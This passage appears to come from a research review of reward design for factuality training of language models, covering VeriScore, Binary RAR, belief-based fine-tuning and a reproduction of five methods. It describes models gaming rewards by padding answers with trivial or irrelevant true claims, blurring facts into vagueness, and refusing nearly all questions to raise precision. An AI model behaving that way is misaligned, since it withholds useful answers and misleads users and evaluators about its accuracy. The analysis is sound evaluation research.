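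The precision term, S/(T + 1), is slightly lower than ordinary precision. The added 1 prevents division by zero and penalises very short answers, so one supported claim out of one earns only 50%. Another claim raises the term's expected value if its chance of being supported is greater than the term's current value. That value is 55% for an answer with six supported claims out of ten, and rises to 86% if the model deletes the four unsupported ones. Few guesses about an obscure engineer are that likely to be supported, but a trivial claim such as "Brennike was a person who had a career" always is. As an answer becomes more accurate, risky additions therefore become less likely to raise the term's expected value, while trivial ones still raise it.

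The detail term, ln(1 + S), should stop the model from dropping too much. It does not penalize unsupported claims, so by itself it would make every guess worth trying. The logarithm makes each additional supported claim add less, so the first adds 0.69 and the tenth only 0.10. However, the term gives a trivial claim the same weight as a birth date.

The relevance term, μw, should discourage off-topic answers. It could also discourage honest ones if the judge prefers the original model's fuller but partly invented biography. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, report that the released settings have λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, which removes the detail term and limits what relevance can add to 0.1.

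The table applies the precision and detail terms, before weighting, to a biography with six supported claims and four false ones.

| Change to the biography | Supported claims | Precision | Precision term | Detail term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.55 | 1.95 |
| Drop the false claims silently | 6 of 6 | 100% | 0.86 | 1.95 |
| Drop them and say what is missing | 6 of 6 | 100% | 0.86 | 1.95 |
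| Blur them until they are true | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0.91 | 2.40 |
| Keep them and add ten trivial truths | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0.76 | 2.83 |
| Keep only one true claim | 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Refuse to write it | None | Undefined | 0 | 0 |

An answer that admits a gap in the model's knowledge scores no higher than one that hides it, and an answer that covers the gap with vague wording scores higher than either. These two reward terms give a refusal zero, the same score as a biography in which every claim is false.

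The published results were good by the method's own measures. Precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1% on biographies and from 60.2% to 79.7% on Alpaca-Fact, a set of requests for factual information. On Alpaca-Fact, the number of supported claims per answer also rose, from 30.7 to 36.9, so the gain in precision there did not come simply from shortening answers. However, these figures don't measure how many of the additional claims a reader would have wanted.

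In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 8B with VeriScore as the reward. The model could exploit this reward with facts that were true but irrelevant, or with high-level statements that were trivially true. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to general requests, fell from 54.7 to 42.2.

### All or nothing

Chen and colleagues propose a simpler reward, which they call Binary RAR, for binary retrieval-augmented reward. It works in three steps:

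1. Before training, a program collects up to ten web pages relevant to each request.
2. When the model answers, a search program picks the eight excerpts that best match the answer.
3. A second language model reads the answer and the excerpts together. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none.

Padding can't raise this reward, because adding ten trivial truths to a reply leaves any contradiction in place. In the table above, the original biography and the padded one would both earn 0. The other five replies, including the single claim and the refusal, would all earn 1.

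The reward therefore favours short answers even more than precision does. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing and the claims are independent, an answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time and one with twenty passes 36% of the time. The reward includes no credit for the extra detail, and only the penalty for drifting from the original model discourages nearly empty answers.

Chen and colleagues found that, with a weak penalty for drifting, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers that earned the reward but lowered its AlpacaEval score. Tripling the penalty prevented this. But they used the weaker penalty for their main 8B model, so the strength needed probably depends on the model.

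The check also detects only contradictions, so if none of the excerpts mentions Brennike's birth date, an invented one passes. Chen and colleagues excluded requests with fewer than three web pages, which makes such gaps less common in training, but some details can still be missing even for a well-documented person.

The table gives Qwen3 8B's results on two tests of long answers and on AlpacaEval. WildHallucination covers a wider range of subjects than biographies.

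| Reward used in training | Unsupported claims: biographies | Unsupported claims: WildHallucination | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7 |
| General quality, rated by a judge | 80.4% | 50.3% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9 |

Binary RAR and VeriScore reduced unsupported claims by similar amounts on WildHallucination, so Binary RAR's clearest advantage is its AlpacaEval result. Chen and colleagues stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of ten tests of general ability, yet the VeriScore model they report had lost 23% on AlpacaEval. The rule may not have constrained both models equally, which could explain part of Binary RAR's advantage.

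Training cut the average biography from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, going from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. The correct claims may have become less specific, since replacing a correct date with a correct decade would leave the count unchanged. The AlpacaEval result is somewhat reassuring, because the shorter answers won about as often as the original model's, but it doesn't measure detail in biographies.

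Chen and colleagues say the trained model sometimes acknowledges uncertainty about particular facts in long answers, but they don't report how often. A typical biography lost about 16 claims, and we can't tell how many of those omissions a reader would notice.

The change is easier to see on short questions, where the reward also gives 1 for either a right answer or an abstention. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA's multiple-choice science questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA. Right answers, calculated from the reported figures, fell from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. When Chen and colleagues made the model answer every question, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

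The drift penalty and the choice of when to stop training seem to have kept the model answering and preserved most of its right answers. The reward alone wouldn't have ensured this, because a model that maximised only the reward could abstain on every question, as some of the small models trained with other rewards did.

### Training on what a model believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* changes the training text instead of using a reward. The researchers started with either Wikipedia passages or biographies that the model had written, then filtered the claims in different ways. One filter kept claims that Wikipedia supported. Another kept claims that a probe of the model's internal activity predicted to be true. The researchers treated the probe's predictions as the model's beliefs.

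The results below are for biographies by Mistral-7B.

| Source of the training text | Claims kept | Precision after training | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 29.6% | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | Supported by Wikipedia | 54.9% | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia | Believed by the model | 66.9% | 32.2% |
| Model's own biographies | Random selection | 53.4% | 28.5% |
| Model's own biographies | Supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 27.6% |
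| Model's own biographies | Believed by the model | 76.6% | 29.3% |

Training on the model's beliefs worked best, even though Wikipedia supported only 85.6% of the claims in that training text. A likely reason is that the claims were already familiar to the model. Training on unfamiliar facts, even true ones, may teach a model to state facts without a basis. This would also explain why training on accurate Wikipedia passages worked less well than training on the model's own, less accurate writing.

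But the model may also have learned to be vague. Where the two filters disagreed about a claim in Mistral's biographies, the claims accepted only by the probe averaged 5.8 words, and those accepted only by the Wikipedia check averaged 7.0. In one set of examples about George Washington, only the probe accepted that his mother remarried, while only the Wikipedia check accepted that he was born at Popes Creek Landing. The comparison kept the same number of claims for each method but did not match their specificity, so some of the 7-point advantage over the Wikipedia filter could come from vaguer claims.

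Shortening accounts for part of the gain. Selecting claims at random raised precision by 24 points, about half the gain from selecting them by belief. The random selection still used some information, because the number of claims to keep depended on how many had survived the other filters. The model could therefore learn to say little about people it knew little about, even when the claims were chosen at random.

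The researchers recognised that counting claims says nothing about how informative they are. Two people therefore rated the detail in 100 biographies from the belief-trained model, ignoring whether the statements were true:

- 0: no non-trivial information, or an abstention
- 1: vague or awkward text that leaves gaps the reader wants filled
- 2: a solid answer with many details

The average score was 0.95, or about 1.15 without the 17 abstentions. Both raters gave the top score to 37% of the biographies. One reply that scored 0 was "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." An apology for knowing nothing about Wentzel would also have scored 0. That is reasonable for a scale of detail, but a reader who gets the apology knows to look elsewhere, while the empty sentence looks like a short biography.

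Precision would favour an empty apology, because it contains no claims to check. The researchers report abstentions separately, so apologies remain visible in the results, but they still group trivial biographies with informative ones.

### Choosing a level of factuality

Gong and colleagues let the user choose the trade-off by stating what share of a biography's facts must be correct. The targets in their training examples ranged from 10%, which required almost no deletions, to 100%.

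Even after training, Mistral-7B usually missed the stricter targets. The table shows the share of 183 biographies that met each one.

| Method | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no target stated | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Original model, target in the prompt | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Trained model, target in the prompt | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

The trained model met the hardest target more often than the easier ones. Every biography with 100% of its facts correct also has at least 80% correct, so a user who needed 80% would have been more likely to get it by asking for 100%. Average factuality rose with the target, so the model had learned to respond to it, but it did not reliably reach the level requested in the prompt.

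The wording of the prompt may be part of the problem. It asked for information that the model was, say, 90% confident in, which suggests judging each fact separately. The score instead measured the share of correct facts in the whole biography. A model could include only facts that were 90% likely to be right and still produce many biographies that fell below the target by chance.

Gong and colleagues also found that, at the same level of factuality, the trained model generally gave more information than the original, though they describe the gap as not large. They formally define informativeness as the total number of facts in the output, correct or not, although their introduction describes it as supported facts relative to length. Under the formal definition, an invented date or an empty sentence adds as much information as Brennike's real birthplace.

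Gong and colleagues' method discarded an example if no selection of facts from the biography could meet the target. Their model could therefore learn which facts to omit, but not when to say that it couldn't write a biography. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* used an apology for such examples instead of discarding them.

### Five methods under one test

Most of these studies used different models, questions and graders, so their results are hard to compare. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published independent reproductions of five methods, including FactGRPO.

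FLAME trains the model on pairs of answers, favouring the more precise answer in each pair. FactAlign labels answers as desirable or undesirable by their F1 at 100, and also labels individual sentences. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewards short answers and also checks facts in the reasoning that precedes them. FAITH estimates whether the model has the knowledge to answer, adds that estimate to the prompt, and makes the reward depend on it.

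Amatya and colleagues first followed each method's original set-up as closely as they could.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: biography precision | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| FLAME: win rate for helpfulness | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign: change in F1 at 100 after retraining | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL: SimpleQA accuracy, refusals excluded | 1.92% → 4.56% | 2.00% → 5.71% |
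| FactGRPO: biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH: mean change in precision | +1.20 points | +0.33 points |

No method reproduced in full. FLAME improved factuality as claimed, but it did not preserve helpfulness. FactAlign's released model did improve on its starting point by 2.7 points, with more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones. The retrained version used a smaller model and left out some general training data, which FactAlign's own experiments had shown to be important.

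On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released KnowRL model gave fewer correct answers than the original model but scored higher on the published measure, which excludes refusals. The original model refused about 51 questions and got 9 right, which is 2.00% of the 449 it answered. The released model refused about 465 and got 2 right, which is 5.71% of the 35 it answered.

The reward helps explain the refusals. A correct answer earns 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1, so answering scores better than refusing on average only when the model is more than two-thirds likely to be right. Four of Amatya and colleagues' own KnowRL runs ended with the model refusing at least 97% of questions. A run with preliminary training and a lower learning rate almost never refused.

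### The common benchmark

Amatya and colleagues then trained all five methods on Llama 3.1 8B and compared them on the same questions. They scored long answers with VeriScore and short ones with a language-model judge. The table includes biography precision before and after removing claims that a language model classified as irrelevant to the request.

| Method | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision | Precision after relevance filter | SimpleQA: right, abstained |
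|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 3.4%, 81.2% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 3.2%, 85.1% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 3.2%, 81.3% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 3.2%, 82.2% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 5.2%, 41.4% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 4.9%, 0% |

No method produced a substantial overall improvement. FactGRPO had a small but statistically significant gain in F1 on biographies after the relevance filter, from 0.325 to 0.342. The gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues raised K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, from 20 to 23. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and to 17.0% with FAITH, but stayed close to the original with the other methods.

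FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because it wrote almost nothing. Its average length fell from 274 words to 3. On Alpaca-Fact, most of its replies contained no claims, and the grader gave these zero precision, so FAITH scored 10.1%. Excluding them would raise the score to 78.1%. FAITH can therefore look like the best or the worst of the six models, depending on how the grader scores replies without claims.

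FLAME shows a milder version of the problem on SimpleQA. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but it abstained more often and answered slightly fewer questions correctly overall.

### Irrelevant claims

For the methods that wrote long answers, the relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. It found supported but irrelevant claims in about two-fifths of these methods' long answers.

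One FactGRPO version, when asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, replied that it might have no information about him. It then explained what garden designers do, listed some famous ones, and apologised again. The precision term gave this reply 0.93, but would have given it 0 if it had stopped after the first admission. The reward therefore came entirely from the padding, although the padding hid little from the reader because it followed a plain admission of ignorance.

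This version was trained without the relevance term. Adding it would hardly have changed the incentive, because it could contribute at most 0.1. An ordinary biography that the judge preferred, with six of its ten claims supported, would score about 0.65, still less than the reply about garden designers. Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with the relevance term and found no measurable benefit.

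They describe FactGRPO's irrelevant claims as reward hacking. The reward clearly credits such claims, but the evidence that training caused them is weaker. Irrelevant supported claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, which is at the bottom of the range for the methods with long answers. Its reward also rose by only 0.014 during the shortened training, so the model had barely begun to exploit it.

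FAITH's one-word answers have a similar explanation. In the preliminary stage, the model copied short reference answers, and by the end of that stage it was already writing three-word biographies. Reinforcement learning didn't change their length. Across the methods, the later training stage made no significant difference to the scores. The study therefore shows that these pipelines can produce bad long answers, but it doesn't establish that the rewards caused them.

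The grader's results also call for caution. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed, the relevance filter was correct for 99% of those it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the fall of 4 to 15 points is an upper bound. VeriScore was correct for 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected, so the precision figures are probably too low. Replacing web search with Wikipedia lowered precision by about 20 points, a larger effect than any of the training methods had, and changed the ranking of the methods.

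### How far the reproduction reaches

Amatya and colleagues compared the five methods on one 8-billion-parameter model and trained it once with each method. They used adapters, small sets of added weights that change the model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. FactGRPO's developers had trained the full model for about 3,700 steps. Amatya and colleagues ran their reproduction for 400, and they acknowledge that this tests about a tenth of the published training, not the complete method. Larger models or longer runs could do better. The comparison did not include Binary RAR.

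The researchers contacted the developers of all five methods about differences between the papers and the released materials. Only FAITH's developers had replied when the study was written. They supplied missing data for the last stage of their system, which corrects answers using retrieved documents, but confirmed that its Llama 3 settings were lost. The data arrived too late for the experiments, so the reproduction leaves out that stage. This omission matters because the full system's published gain is about 10 points and the gain without that stage is 1.2.

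Because of these limits, the study is weak evidence that the methods can't work, but much stronger evidence that a single score can reward a model for saying little, declining nearly everything or changing the subject.

### What a rubric must record

Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting relevance, claim counts and abstention rates alongside precision. Those figures would reveal most of the failures in their study, but they wouldn't show whether a reply admitted a gap or left it unmentioned. Finding that out requires checking the reply against a list of expected items.

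| What to record | What it helps distinguish |
|---|---|
| Correct answers as a share of all requests, with abstentions shown separately | Better answers from fewer attempts |
| The number of relevant, non-repeated claims | Useful detail from padding |
| How specific each correct claim is | An exact date from a decade or an empty phrase |
| Whether each missing item has a note saying so | An admitted gap from silence |
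| Whether the model gives the missing fact when asked directly | Restraint from withholding a known fact |

A training reward could use the same records. Suppose each wanted item scores 1 if it is correct, 0 if the model says it doesn't know, −0.25 if it is left out without comment, and −1 if it is wrong. For the five items about Brennike, the biography with two invented dates scores 1, the silent and padded versions score 2.5, and the version that marks the gap scores 3. Refusing the whole request scores 0, so the reward still favors supplying the three facts the model knows.

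None of the five reproduced methods rewards long answers in this way. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related approach that prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training and separately penalizes excessive length. The penalty would discourage padding, but it could also discourage a useful note about what is missing unless the grader exempted such notes.

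Penalizing irrelevant claims would be risky with current graders. In the hand-checked sample, nearly half of the claims the filter rejected were in fact relevant. If that rate holds generally, a penalty would teach the model to leave out details that readers want. Giving rejected claims no credit is safer, because a model that includes a mislabeled claim misses a point but scores no lower than if it had left the claim out.
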